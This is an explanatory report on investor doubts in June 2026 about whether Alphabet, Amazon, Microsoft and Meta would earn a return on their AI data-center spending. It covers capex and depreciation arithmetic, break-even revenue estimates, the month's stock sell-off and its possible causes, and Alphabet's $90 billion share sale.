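# Investor doubts in June 2026 about the return on big technology companies' AI spending

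## What hyperscalers buy and how investors judge the return

In June 2026, shares in large American technology companies fell sharply as investors asked when the companies' spending on artificial intelligence (AI) would earn a profit. The doubts centered on Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram). Together, the four planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mainly on AI data centers, according to the Associated Press article *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026).

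A data center is a building full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent much of their computing power to other businesses, which is called cloud computing. Meta mostly uses its machines to run its own apps. Some analysts also count the software company Oracle as a hyperscaler.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Much of the capex for an AI data center goes on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), describes current Nvidia systems that pack 72 accelerators into one rack and need liquid cooling. It estimates that the newest AI sites cost $15 million to $20 million per megawatt of power to build,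 compared with about $10 million for an older cloud site. Accelerators are used for training, which produces an AI model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Companies earn money from inference, so Lee and Greenbaum expect a long training phase to delay the return.

### One data center in the accounts

A company building a hypothetical $10 billion site, with $6 billion for servers and other equipment and $4 billion for buildings, would start paying before the site earned any revenue. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in 2026 that Amazon typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers. Lee and Greenbaum warn that the wait can grow because builders have to queue for grid connections, permits, transformers and skilled workers.

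Profit hardly changes during construction because, on the books, the company has exchanged cash for an asset of equal value. Once the site opens, the company deducts part of the cost from profit each year over the asset's expected life, which is called depreciation. If the equipment lasts six years and the buildings 20, depreciation is $1 billion a year for the equipment plus $0.2 billion for the buildings, or $1.2 billion in total. Depreciation can lag far behind spending. Alphabet's finance chief reported on the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that capex in 2025 was $91.4 billion, while depreciation was only $21.1 billion, even after rising 38%.

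Revenue comes last, and only if the site has power and customers use it. Suppose the full site brings in $3.1 billion a year, and electricity, staff and other running costs take 30% of that. After $1.2 billion of depreciation, about $1 billion is left, a 10% return on the outlay. If customers fill only half the site, revenue and running costs halve but depreciation stays the same, so the company makes a small loss.

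Profit therefore looks better than the cash position while a company is building and can look worse after it stops, so investors also watch free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure (capex). In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet generated $45.8 billion in cash from operations and spent $35.7 billion on capex, leaving $10.1 billion, according to its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter, its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months had dropped to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier.

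Free cash flow counts capital spending when it is paid, while depreciation spreads the expense over later years. But free cash flow also reflects costs other than data-center construction. A European Commission fine and inventory purchases for Alphabet's chip-system business also lowered the company's third-quarter figure. Free cash flow also excludes signed commitments until they are paid. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, as Fitzgerald notes, plus $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to start.

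Companies under pressure over cash tend to point to their backlog, the value of signed contracts for services they haven't yet delivered. It appears in the accounts as remaining performance obligations. The backlog at Google Cloud, Alphabet's cloud business, nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion at the end of March 2026. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* puts it at $514 billion by the middle of the year. Both times, Alphabet expected just over half to become revenue within 24 months and the rest later. A backlog measures sales before costs, and the company still has to build and power much of the capacity it has sold. It also includes each customer's full commitment, even when the customer is a young company. Jassy cited a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is an AI lab (a company whose main business is building AI models).

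Companies often quote current sales as annualized revenue, or a "run rate", which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Microsoft's AI business had passed $37 billion on this measure by spring 2026. Jassy put the AI run rate at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, at more than $15 billion. The measure is useful when a business is growing too fast for last year's total to reflect its current size. But it rests on the assumption that the latest period will repeat, it leaves out costs, and each company decides what to include. Jassy put the run rate of Amazon's chip business at more than $20 billion, and said it would be about $50 billion if Amazon counted its chips the way an independent chip seller does. Customers pay for those chips through their AWS bills, so adding the chip figure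 to AWS revenue counts the same sales twice.

### The 2026 budget and why the totals differ

The $720 billion is the sum of the four companies' capex guidance, their own forecasts of capital expenditure for the year. In early February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the total at about $650 billion. The companies then raised their guidance, but on June 25 Fortune (2026) still cited a JPMorgan forecast of $650 billion for the hyperscalers in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. By the end of October, Fitzgerald put the four companies' total at $720 billion to $740 billion, a range that started at June's upper limit.

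Other totals cover different companies. In March, S&P Global (2026) put the total for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, without Meta, at $495 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) included Oracle and estimated that roughly 75% of the total, or $450 billion, was tied directly to AI. The AI share is always an estimate because companies do not split their capex that way. For example, Amazon's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026 included $51.1 billion for AWS, which sells a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

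An estimate of AI spending alone can also exceed the four companies' total budget. Lee and Greenbaum estimate $765 billion for 2026, starting from forecasts of Nvidia's chip sales to all buyers and adding the cost of the buildings and power supply those chips need.

### How much revenue would be enough

The following calculation illustrates how much customers would have to pay each year to justify $720 billion. It uses the same split as the hypothetical site above, with 60% ($432 billion) spent on equipment and 40% ($288 billion) on buildings that last 20 years.

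| Per year | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment | $72 billion | $108 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| 10% return on $720 billion | $72 billion | $72 billion |
| Needed after running costs | $158 billion | $194 billion |
| Revenue needed if running costs take 30% | $226 billion | $278 billion |

With a six-year asset life, depreciation is about $86 billion a year, and the return adds $72 billion. Running costs leave 70 cents of each dollar of revenue, so covering both takes about $226 billion in annual revenue.

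AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure took in roughly $278 billion combined in 2025, according to figures in *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?*, a study by the brokerage LPL (Shipp and Beale, 2026). One year's budget therefore has to generate revenue equal to four-fifths of that total, or all of it if the equipment lasts four years. Some of this can be existing revenue, because part of the budget replaces worn-out machines.

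The split between equipment and buildings follows Alphabet, which put about 60% of its technical investment into servers and 40% into data centers and networking. Lee and Greenbaum give the usual estimates of useful life as four to six years for AI chips and about 20 for buildings, though analysts dispute which end of the range for chips is right. The 30% for running costs is the least certain figure. In Shipp and Beale's composite of the three clouds, operating profit was 30.8% of revenue in 2025 and depreciation 16.8%, so everything else, including salaries and some research, took about 52%. At that rate, the needed revenue rises from $226 billion to about $330 billion. The calculation also applies the 10% return to the full $720 billion every year, although customers' payments gradually return the money. Applying it only to the amount still outstanding, as with a mortgage, lowers the original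 $226 billion to about $190 billion.

A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot calculate the full return, because the companies use much of the capacity themselves instead of selling it to customers. Alphabet expected just over half of its machine-learning computing power to go to its cloud business in 2026, with the rest going to its own products and model research. If AI improves ad placement, Alphabet counts the gain as advertising revenue and does not report AI's contribution separately. The same is true of AI in Meta's advertising and Microsoft's office software.

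Comparing Microsoft's $37 billion and AWS's $15 billion in sales with the $226 billion is unfair to the companies. Those sales came largely from equipment bought in earlier years, and Jassy expected much of AWS's 2026 spending to earn its money in 2027 and 2028.

Growth also distorts the cash figures. A company might spend $10 billion on sites in one year, $20 billion the next and $40 billion the year after. Each $10 billion brings in $2.2 billion a year after running costs, starting one year after the spending. In the third year the company spends $40 billion and collects $6.6 billion, so its free cash flow is minus $33.4 billion, even though every site earns its 10%. Jassy defends Amazon's low cash flow this way, and the arithmetic is sound. But a company with failing sites would report a similar figure while it kept building, so low free cash flow doesn't show whether the sites are earning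 a good return.

Published break-even estimates range widely, largely because they measure different things. *AI's $1.5T Question*, by the venture investor David Cahn (dcahn, 2026), takes about $750 billion of hyperscaler data-center capex for 2026 and doubles it, assuming that the hyperscaler and the AI company selling the product together keep a 50% margin. The resulting $1.5 trillion is a lifetime total for one year's spending, and spread over six years it comes to $250 billion a year, close to the $226 billion above. The agreement is partly luck, because Cahn sets no rate of return and counts what end users pay, while the $226 billion figure counts what the hyperscalers collect.

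JPMorgan's best-known figure is $650 billion a year, which J.P. Morgan Asset Management presented in January 2026 as the revenue needed for a 10% return on AI investment. That equals $35 a month from every iPhone user. The figure matches February's capex total only by coincidence. The original wording, which Tom's Hardware reproduced, covers the bank's modeled investments through 2030 and assumes that the revenue continues forever. The requirement looks lenient, because a 10% return on the roughly $5 trillion build-out is $500 billion a year, which leaves only $150 billion for electricity, staff and replacing chips every few years.

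Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) is at the high end, with $500 billion of annual capex corresponding to $2 trillion of annual revenue. This follows from Bain's view that cloud providers can sustain capex of about 25% of revenue. Shipp and Beale estimate that the big clouds' capex was far above that in 2025, at 75% to 80% of their revenue. Either spending has to fall relative to sales, or cloud computing now needs more capital per dollar of revenue than Bain's ratio allows for.

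Shipp and Beale ask how fast revenue must grow. They measure the return as yearly operating profit after tax divided by the capital in use, which was 16.7% for the three clouds in 2025. If revenue grows about 34% a year until 2030, as analysts forecast on average, the return ends at 17.1%. If revenue grows 22% a year and the companies are late to cut spending, the return falls to 8.7%. If revenue grows just under 18% a year and spending stays high, the return falls to 4.7%, which is below the cost of capital, even though revenue more than doubles in five years.

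## The June 2026 sell-off and its explanations

Investors had already been through one AI scare that year. On Friday, February 13, 2026, shortly after the four companies' spending plans reached $650 billion, stocks and gold fell around the world, and Fortune attributed the selling to fear about AI. The war in Iran then deepened the losses. By the last weekend of March, each of the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) was at least 10% below its high of the past year, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft was about 32% below its October peak and Meta was down about 25%.

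Stock prices started to recover at the end of March, when serious negotiations to end the war began. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, then rose for nine straight weeks and set a record in early June. Chip stocks led the rally and were also the first to fall.

### Early June: chip shares break first

Broadcom, which designs AI chips for large technology companies, disappointed investors with its forecast of AI chip sales. Its shares closed more than 12.5% lower on Thursday, June 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed amid tech pullback* (2026). Other chip shares fell too, but the S&P 500 closed 0.4% higher, and health and financial shares each gained about 3%.

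The selling spread the next day, June 5. The S&P 500 closed down 2.6%, its worst day since October, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed down 4.2%. The Associated Press's *Markets have worst day since October* (2026) lists closing losses of 13.3% for the memory-chip maker Micron, 6.2% for Nvidia and another 7.9% for Broadcom, which had lost almost a fifth of its value in two days.

On June 5, the Labor Department also reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, more than double what analysts expected, which made it more likely that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates. Meta closed 5.5% lower that day after a report that it might sell new shares to pay for AI infrastructure. Even so, almost as many S&P 500 companies rose as fell. The index dropped so far because it weights companies by market value, and the largest are technology companies.

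Prices then swung both ways. On Monday, June 8, the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, closed 8.3% lower, while Micron gained 9.9% in New York. On Tuesday the Kospi won back nearly all of its loss, but American shares fell. *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week* (Choe, 2026) reported that by 1 p.m. Micron had gone from a 4.2% gain to a 7.6% loss, the S&P 500 was down 1.7% and the Nasdaq Composite was down 2.9%. The day ended better than those figures suggest. Fortune reported in a headline that evening that investors had dumped nearly $1 trillion of technology shares by midday and then "clawed it back".

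SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began trading on June 12 after an initial public offering that Reuters had expected to be the largest in history. Investors treated it partly as an AI company because it plans to put AI data centers in space. Its shares rose above $200 within days and then began to fall.

Microsoft also fell in June, and a large part of its decline came between the dramatic sessions, on days that made few headlines. According to daily prices from StatMuse, it closed at $416.67 on June 5 and $379.40 on June 18, a loss of 8.9% in nine trading days.

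### June 22 and 23: the spenders fall, then the suppliers

On Monday, June 22, Alphabet and Amazon each closed about 5% lower, and SpaceX closed 16% lower at roughly $155. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.3%. Around midday, Meta and Microsoft were each down about 3%, while most chip shares were higher and Micron was up 5.8% at a record high, according to Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026). David Wagner of the investment firm Aptus Capital Advisors told Reuters that the market was separating companies "receiving the checks" from those "writing the checks".

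That division lasted one day. Before American markets opened on Tuesday, June 23, heavy selling in Seoul forced a halt in trading. The Kospi fell nearly 10%, and its two big memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, each fell about 12%. In New York, the selling then hit the companies that had just been rising. Micron closed 13.2% lower, according to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment*, and the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 3.3%. The S&P 500 closed down 1.4%. Newsday (2026) reports that Sandisk, a data-storage company, closed down 13.6% and a fund that holds chip shares closed down 7.9%.

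That day Ruwitch (2026), in *Is AI 'one big bubble?'*, a report for the US public radio network NPR, wrote that the selling was starting to reflect doubts about whether the AI spending boom was worth it. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said the market kept swinging between believing that AI raises productivity and all these companies win, and believing that AI is a waste of time that will never repay the investment and the whole thing is "one big bubble". Mark Vena, chief executive of SmartTech Research, said investors were trying to digest it all and asking, "Are we going to start to see returns?"

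Luria was describing undecided investors, which fits Micron's sharp rises and falls better than a settled loss of faith would. Ruwitch attributed Micron's drop, the largest in his story, mostly to nerves before the company's results, due the next day. The stock had risen nearly 800% in a year, and investors were watching the results for signs that AI spending would continue. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI lab, were considering IPOs of their own. Both had revenue, but he called their long-term profitability an open question.

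To show the scale of the spending, Ruwitch cited the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. It puts corporate investment in AI at more than $580 billion in the past year, on top of over $1 trillion in the four years before. The Stanford figure counts corporate investment in AI worldwide, including money put into AI startups, while the four hyperscalers' $720 billion budget is for their own capex. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how fast spending grew.

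The rest of the week was calmer for chip companies than for the Magnificent Seven. Micron published strong results, and several AI shares rebounded on June 25, when the market closed mixed. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/25/2026* (2026) reported that Apple fell that day after raising prices on many of its products. Over the week, the Nasdaq Composite lost about 4% and each of the seven lost 3% to 8%, according to *美股连跌核心逻辑* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Eight of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose.

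### What the companies lost over the month

Stocks recovered slightly on June 30, when the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.5%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, closed at a record that day. The S&P 500 still fell for the month, after two strong months.

The Magnificent Seven together lost about $2.3 trillion in market value in June, according to *Why has Wall Street fallen out of love with the 'Magnificent Seven'?* (Cingari, 2026, Euronews). *Magnificent Seven lost a combined US$2.2T in market value in June* (Hemmadi, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure on the afternoon of June 30, when prices were recovering.

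Sources give different June losses for individual companies. Benzinga, citing CNBC, reported that Microsoft fell 20% for the month, Nvidia about 13%, and Amazon and Apple about 8% each. According to Axios' *How the Mag 7 became the Lag 7* (2026), Microsoft was down 18.1% for the month at the close on June 29. It gained 1.2% on June 30, which reduced the loss to about 17%, in line with the 17.2% in Associated Press' *US stocks rise and trim their losses for June* (2026). Amazon was down 11.2% for the month at the close on June 29. CNBC's figures are therefore too high for Microsoft and too low for Amazon, and a cutoff a day earlier or later is unlikely to explain both errors.

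Nvidia's loss is harder to determine. Cingari puts it at just over 5%, while the other figure is 13%. The stock's 2.6% gain on June 30 doesn't explain the difference, because it would only have cut a 13% loss to about 11%. Cingari's figure is safer to use because his numbers for Microsoft and Meta match closing prices.

| Company | Change in June 2026 | Measured to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −35.1% | June 30 close | Associated Press |
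| Microsoft | −17.2% | June 30 close | Associated Press |
| Amazon | about −12% | end of June | Cingari |
| Meta | about −11% | end of June | Cingari |
| Apple | −9.7% | June 29 close | Axios |
| Alphabet | nearly −6% | end of June | Cingari |
| Nvidia | just over −5% | end of June | Cingari |
| Tesla | roughly flat | end of June | Cingari |

Chip stocks as a group rose in June despite some terrible days, while the Magnificent Seven fell, and any explanation of the sell-off has to account for both. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was up about 6% for the month with one session to go, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *七大科技巨头市值蒸发2.3万亿美元，市场担忧AI投入回报不及预期* (2026). An index of the Magnificent Seven was down 10%.

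### Doubt about returns

Most reports at the time gave this explanation, and the monthly figures support it. Oracle and Microsoft, which were spending heavily on data centers, fell furthest, and Amazon and Meta also lost more than a tenth of their value. Oracle had alarmed investors with a surge in AI spending and debt. Cingari cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers' capital spending had risen from about 70% of operating cash flow in 2025 to nearly 100% in 2026, leaving little for dividends or share buybacks.

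Doubt about returns can take two forms, with different implications for share prices. Investors may think that hyperscalers will keep buying chips but earn too little from them, in which case hyperscalers' shares should fall while chip companies keep their profits. Or investors may think that hyperscalers will soon cut back, in which case chip companies' shares should fall at least as much. Share price moves on June 22 and over the month as a whole fit the first explanation. Those on June 4 fit the second, since Broadcom's forecast was direct news about demand for AI chips. Those on June 23 could fit the second too, although no hyperscaler had announced a cut. Philip Straehl, chief investment officer at Morningstar Wealth, had warned the week before that the build-out could end in oversupply, falling prices for computing power and a pullback in investment, with chip companies "particularly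 exposed".

Some of the falls don't fit either version. Apple lost almost a tenth of its value, though it isn't one of the big builders of data centers. Its fall was partly due to the price of memory chips, which AI demand had pushed up. Alphabet fell on June 22 as John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at its Google DeepMind laboratory, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Axios attributed the fall mostly to Alphabet's loss of AI talent, but that can't fully explain the day's falls, since Amazon fell about as much.

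None of the four hyperscalers reported quarterly results in June, so investors learned almost nothing new about what AI was earning. They did get news about how companies would fund their AI spending. Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale, Meta was reportedly considering one, and SpaceX started selling notes, a form of debt, on the day its shares fell 16%. June's doubts were probably as much about funding as about eventual profit.

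Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that demand for AI computing was still at least five times the supply, and that he did not think the drivers had changed meaningfully. He may well have been right about demand, but investors can sell because of a worry that turns out to be wrong.

### Profit-taking after a long rally

Profit-taking means selling shares that have risen in order to lock in the gain, and it can happen without bad news. Brock Weimer of the brokerage Edward Jones thought it was the likely reason for the June 23 fall, "with no clear catalyst driving the move lower". Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at the bank Wells Fargo, made a similar argument about the June 5 fall in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026). He said chip shares had become "way overbought" and that he didn't expect their rally to end.

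The shares that fell most on the worst days were those that had risen most. Sandisk was still up more than 700% for the year after losing 13.6% on June 23. Marvell, another chip company, had more than tripled and lost 9.4%. The prices of such shares also depend heavily on profit forecasts. Sandisk traded at about 68 times its previous year's profit but only about 11 times the profit analysts expected over the next year. An investor who became a little less sure of that forecast had good reason to sell some shares and take the gain, so a single sale can reflect both profit-taking and doubt about AI spending.

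Profit-taking explains the month as a whole much less well. Figures in 金融界 imply that chip shares had gained roughly 80% for the year by the start of June, against about 7% for the Magnificent Seven. If investors had mainly been cashing in gains, the chip index should have ended June lower, but it rose while the Magnificent Seven fell. Profit-taking fits Microsoft least well, because its shares had spent the spring recovering from a deep fall and investors had no comparable gain to lock in.

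### Higher interest rates

Higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today and data centers more expensive to finance. In ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026), Mike Loukas, chief executive of TrueMark Investments, pointed to the enormous sums going into AI and said the cost of capital did not look like "getting any cheaper in the near term".

Interest rates probably did contribute to the sell-off on June 5. The yield on two-year US government bonds, which closely follows expectations for Federal Reserve policy, jumped from 4.04% just before the jobs report to 4.16%. The ten-year yield, which matters more for the value of distant profits, rose only from 4.50% to 4.54%. That is a small rise to explain a 4.2% fall in the Nasdaq Composite, and Broadcom had already plunged the day before the report.

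Rising yields do not explain the declines later in the month. The ten-year yield slipped on June 9 while technology shares were falling. The Magnificent Seven also fell in the week of June 22, even though the yield dropped by more than 0.1 percentage points as the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz brought oil prices down. That left the yield at 4.37%, lower than just before the jobs report.

Interest rates may still have contributed to the sell-off. Investors still expected the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate, and on June 23 futures prices implied about a 50% chance of an increase by September, higher than a week earlier. Microsoft's shares closed down 3.8% on June 17, their largest one-day loss between June 5 and June 18. That was the day the Fed finished its first meeting under its new chair, Kevin Warsh. One company's loss on one day is weak evidence, but higher rates would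 make borrowing more expensive for companies that were starting to borrow heavily.

### Cash for the SpaceX offering

Axios' *Tech stocks tumble again* suggested on June 9 that fund managers might be selling the past year's winners to pay for shares in SpaceX and the other large IPOs to come. The timing fits this explanation, since SpaceX began trading three days later. So does the fall in Lumentum, which makes optical parts for data centers. Its shares had risen nearly 1,000% in a year and were down more than 10% around midday. Axios offered the explanation only as a possibility, and found no clear cause for the day's selling.

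If investors had been selling mainly to raise cash for the SpaceX offering, the selling should have eased once SpaceX was trading. Microsoft closed 2.3% higher on the next trading day, June 15, but lost that gain within two sessions. The falls of June 22 and 23 came more than a week after the offering. The offering also forced less selling than it might have, because S&P Global had refused to change its entry rules. SpaceX could not quickly join the S&P 500, so funds that track the index did not have to sell other companies' shares to make room for it.

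SpaceX's falling share price could still have hurt the market by raising doubts about how much more stock investors would buy. The shares fell from above $200 to about $155 at the June 22 close, leaving people who had bought near the top with large losses in the year's most prominent new AI-related company. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares too. This explanation is plausible, but the dates can't distinguish it from general doubt about AI, which would also have pushed SpaceX down.

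### Selling that spread from Korea

Seoul's trading day ends before New York's begins, so a fall there can affect the mood of American investors. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, wrote that the halt in Seoul on June 23 created the conditions for the selling in the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix compete with Micron in memory chips, which probably helps explain why Micron was among the hardest hit.

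The timing also counts against Korea as the original cause. Seoul's fall on June 23 followed Monday's losses in New York, and Ruwitch described the nervousness as spilling over from the United States into Asia. Similarly, two weeks earlier, American chip shares plunged on Friday, June 5, and the Kospi fell 8.3% on Monday. Micron then moved in the opposite direction from the Kospi, rising 9.9% in New York that same Monday and falling on Tuesday after the Kospi had soared. Korean selling can explain why the losses on June 23 were concentrated in chip companies, but not why Alphabet and Amazon fell on June 22 or why Microsoft declined slowly.

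### What a price fall reveals about investors' reasons

The price of a share depends on how much profit investors expect, when they expect it and what yearly return they demand for waiting. An investor who wants 8% a year would pay $68 today for a profit of $100 due in five years. She would pay only $58 if she came to expect the profit two years later, if she expected $86 instead of $100, or if she wanted a return of 11.4% a year. Any one of these changes cuts the price by 14%, so the price alone doesn't show which one occurred. A shareholder who sells to raise cash for an IPO can also push the price down without changing her mind about any of the three.

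Comparing many shares over many days helps to test the explanations, because they predict different patterns. For example, when yields and share prices fall together, rising interest rates are a less likely cause. The comparison can't show how many sellers had each motive, and several motives were probably at work in the same session. Analysts' comments in news reports don't show this either, because they are usually informed guesses, made within hours, about what other people are thinking.

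Market value is the latest share price multiplied by all the shares in existence, including those whose owners did nothing, so the $2.3 trillion loss is not the amount investors took out. Every share sold also has a buyer. According to Cingari, investors took a little over $700 million out of the Roundhill Magnificent Seven ETF, a fund that holds all seven companies. It was the fund's worst month for withdrawals since it opened in 2023.

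## Alphabet: selling shares to pay for data centers

Alphabet's shares fell less in June than those of the other three hyperscalers, even though the company began the month by asking investors for $80 billion. Its capital spending forecast for 2026 was $180 billion to $190 billion. Alphabet set that range on April 29, Capital Brief reported, alongside results that pushed its shares up more than 6% in after-hours trading. By June it also forecast a significant increase for 2027, according to the Associated Press.

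On July 22 Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capex to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion on average, according to S&P Global (2026). In October the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, repeated that capex would "increase significantly" in 2027 and put off the details until the next results (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Alphabet had spent $132 billion in the first nine months of the year, so it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to land in July's range.

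### What Alphabet sold, and to whom

Alphabet announced the share sale on Monday, June 1. The money was for "capital expenditures to scale AI infrastructure and global compute" amid "unprecedented customer demand", according to Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026). The total grew to $84.75 billion at pricing and $90 billion after the banks running the sale used their options to buy more, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), by Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb.

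| Part of the sale | Amount | New ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| Public sale of ordinary shares | $20.7 billion | 58 million |
| Private sale to Berkshire Hathaway | $10.0 billion | 28 million |
| Preferred stock that converts in 2029 | $19.3 billion | 44 million to 54 million |
| Gradual sales on the stock exchange | up to $40.0 billion | about 113 million at June's price |

Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built, had been buying Alphabet shares since the third quarter of 2025.

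The preferred stock pays a fixed dividend of 6.25% a year, about $1.2 billion in total, and turns into ordinary shares around May 15, 2029. The terms are in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to regulators. For each $1,000 of preferred stock in the Class A series, holders will get 2.816 shares if the price is then below about $355, and 2.252 shares if it is above about $444. The dividend compensates holders for bearing the loss if the shares fall while missing the first 25% of any gain.

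Alphabet plans to sell new shares under the $40 billion program mostly to cover the tax employees owe when they receive company shares. It has been paying that tax from its own cash, about $10.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* treats $30 billion of the program as an administrative change and puts the real size of the original sale at $50 billion. That describes the purpose fairly, but the cash Alphabet no longer spends on the tax can go to other uses, including data centers. By June 30 the company had sold nothing under the program, and the other three parts of the sale had raised $49.6 billion after costs.

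### How much existing shareholders gave up

Alphabet had 12,116 million shares at the end of March, worth $4.28 trillion at the June sale's average price of about $353.50. The 86 million ordinary shares sold in June reduced each existing share's claim on profit by 0.7%. If the preferred stock converts into the maximum number of shares, the reduction will be 1.1%. If Alphabet also sold the whole $40 billion program at June's price, the total would reach about 253 million new shares and the reduction would be 2%, for example from $10.00 of profit per share to $9.80.

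Dilution increases when the share price falls, because the company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. At $290, roughly where the shares traded on the evening of October 28, Alphabet would have to sell 138 million shares instead of 113 million to complete the $40 billion program, and the total dilution would be 2.2%.

These numbers are small for a sale of this size, and they don't include any earnings from the new money. Alphabet's operating profit was running at about $161 billion a year in the first half of 2026. The $90 billion has to add about $3.4 billion a year, a 3.7% return, to keep operating profit per share unchanged.

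### Why not borrow, or spend less?

That 3.7% is one reason to sell shares. Borrowing $90 billion at the US government's ten-year rate in early June, about 4.5%, would have cost $4.1 billion a year, and companies usually pay a higher rate than the government. A high share price made new shares look cheaper than debt, at least at first. That can reverse over time, because interest on a fixed-rate bond stays the same while the new shareholders own 2% of all later profit.

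Alphabet's long-term debt had already more than doubled in six months, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, and its quarterly interest expense had risen to $1.3 billion from $0.3 billion a year earlier. Alphabet must repay lenders on a fixed date whether or not its data centers are full, but it has no such obligation to ordinary shareholders. Amazon relied on bonds instead of selling shares.

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $84.9 billion, enough to cover its $80.6 billion of capex. But it also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. At the end of June it held $242.5 billion in cash and securities, including $80 billion of SpaceX stock that it could not yet freely sell and about $50 billion that had just come from the share sale. The remaining $113 billion or so was less than the $200.7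 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations due within a year.

Spending less would have meant turning customers away. Alphabet was so short of computing capacity that it was renting some from other companies at a higher cost. S&P Global reported in July that this would reduce the next quarter's profit margin.

Some investors still took the sale as a warning. Alphabet had spent $28.3 billion buying back shares in the first half of 2025, but in the first half of 2026 it bought back none and sold new ones. Buybacks had reduced the number of shares by 123 million during 2025, so the full sale would undo about two years of reductions at that pace. Alphabet had some of the world's highest cash flow, so its search for outside money suggested that the AI budget had outgrown even the cash from its advertising business. Managers also know more about a company's prospects than outsiders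 do, and they have an incentive to sell shares when they think the price is high. But buyers took more shares than Alphabet had first offered, so the doubt was far from universal.

### What the spending was earning

Google Cloud is the best evidence of a return on Alphabet's AI spending. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $24.8 billion, 82% more than a year earlier, and its operating profit tripled to $8.8 billion. Its profit margin rose from 21% to 36%, which Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* counted as "real progress" in making money from AI. Margins normally fall when a company opens data centers faster than it can fill them.

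That margin, though, excludes the cost of much of Alphabet's shared AI research, including the development of its general AI models. Alphabet reports these costs separately, together with some other corporate expenses, and the total was $5.8 billion in the quarter. Charging the full amount to Google Cloud would overstate its costs, since search and YouTube use the models too. With all of it charged, Google Cloud would still have earned $3.0 billion, a 12% margin, compared with a loss of $0.5 billion a year earlier on the same basis.

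The same figures can be used to estimate the return roughly. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit grew by $6.0 billion in a year, or $24 billion on an annual basis. Subtracting the growth in the shared costs leaves about $14 billion. Alphabet's entire capex in 2025 was $91.4 billion, so the pre-tax return was roughly 16%, not counting any benefit to advertising from the new equipment. This estimate could easily be off by several percentage points, because some of the gain came from machines bought before or after 2025, and Wiz also added revenue. It does suggest that the 2025 spending was profitable, but the 2026 budget is more than twice as large.

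The cloud backlog of $514 billion in June makes it more likely that customers will use the new capacity. At the pace Alphabet expected, the backlog would bring in about $130 billion a year until mid-2028. Google Cloud's annualized revenue was already $123 billion in the third quarter, so the backlog would cover roughly the current level of sales for two years. Further growth has to come from new contracts and from customers who pay as they go. The backlog also depends partly on AI labs being able to pay. Since the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet has also counted contracts lasting a year or less, so comparisons with earlier backlogs need some care.

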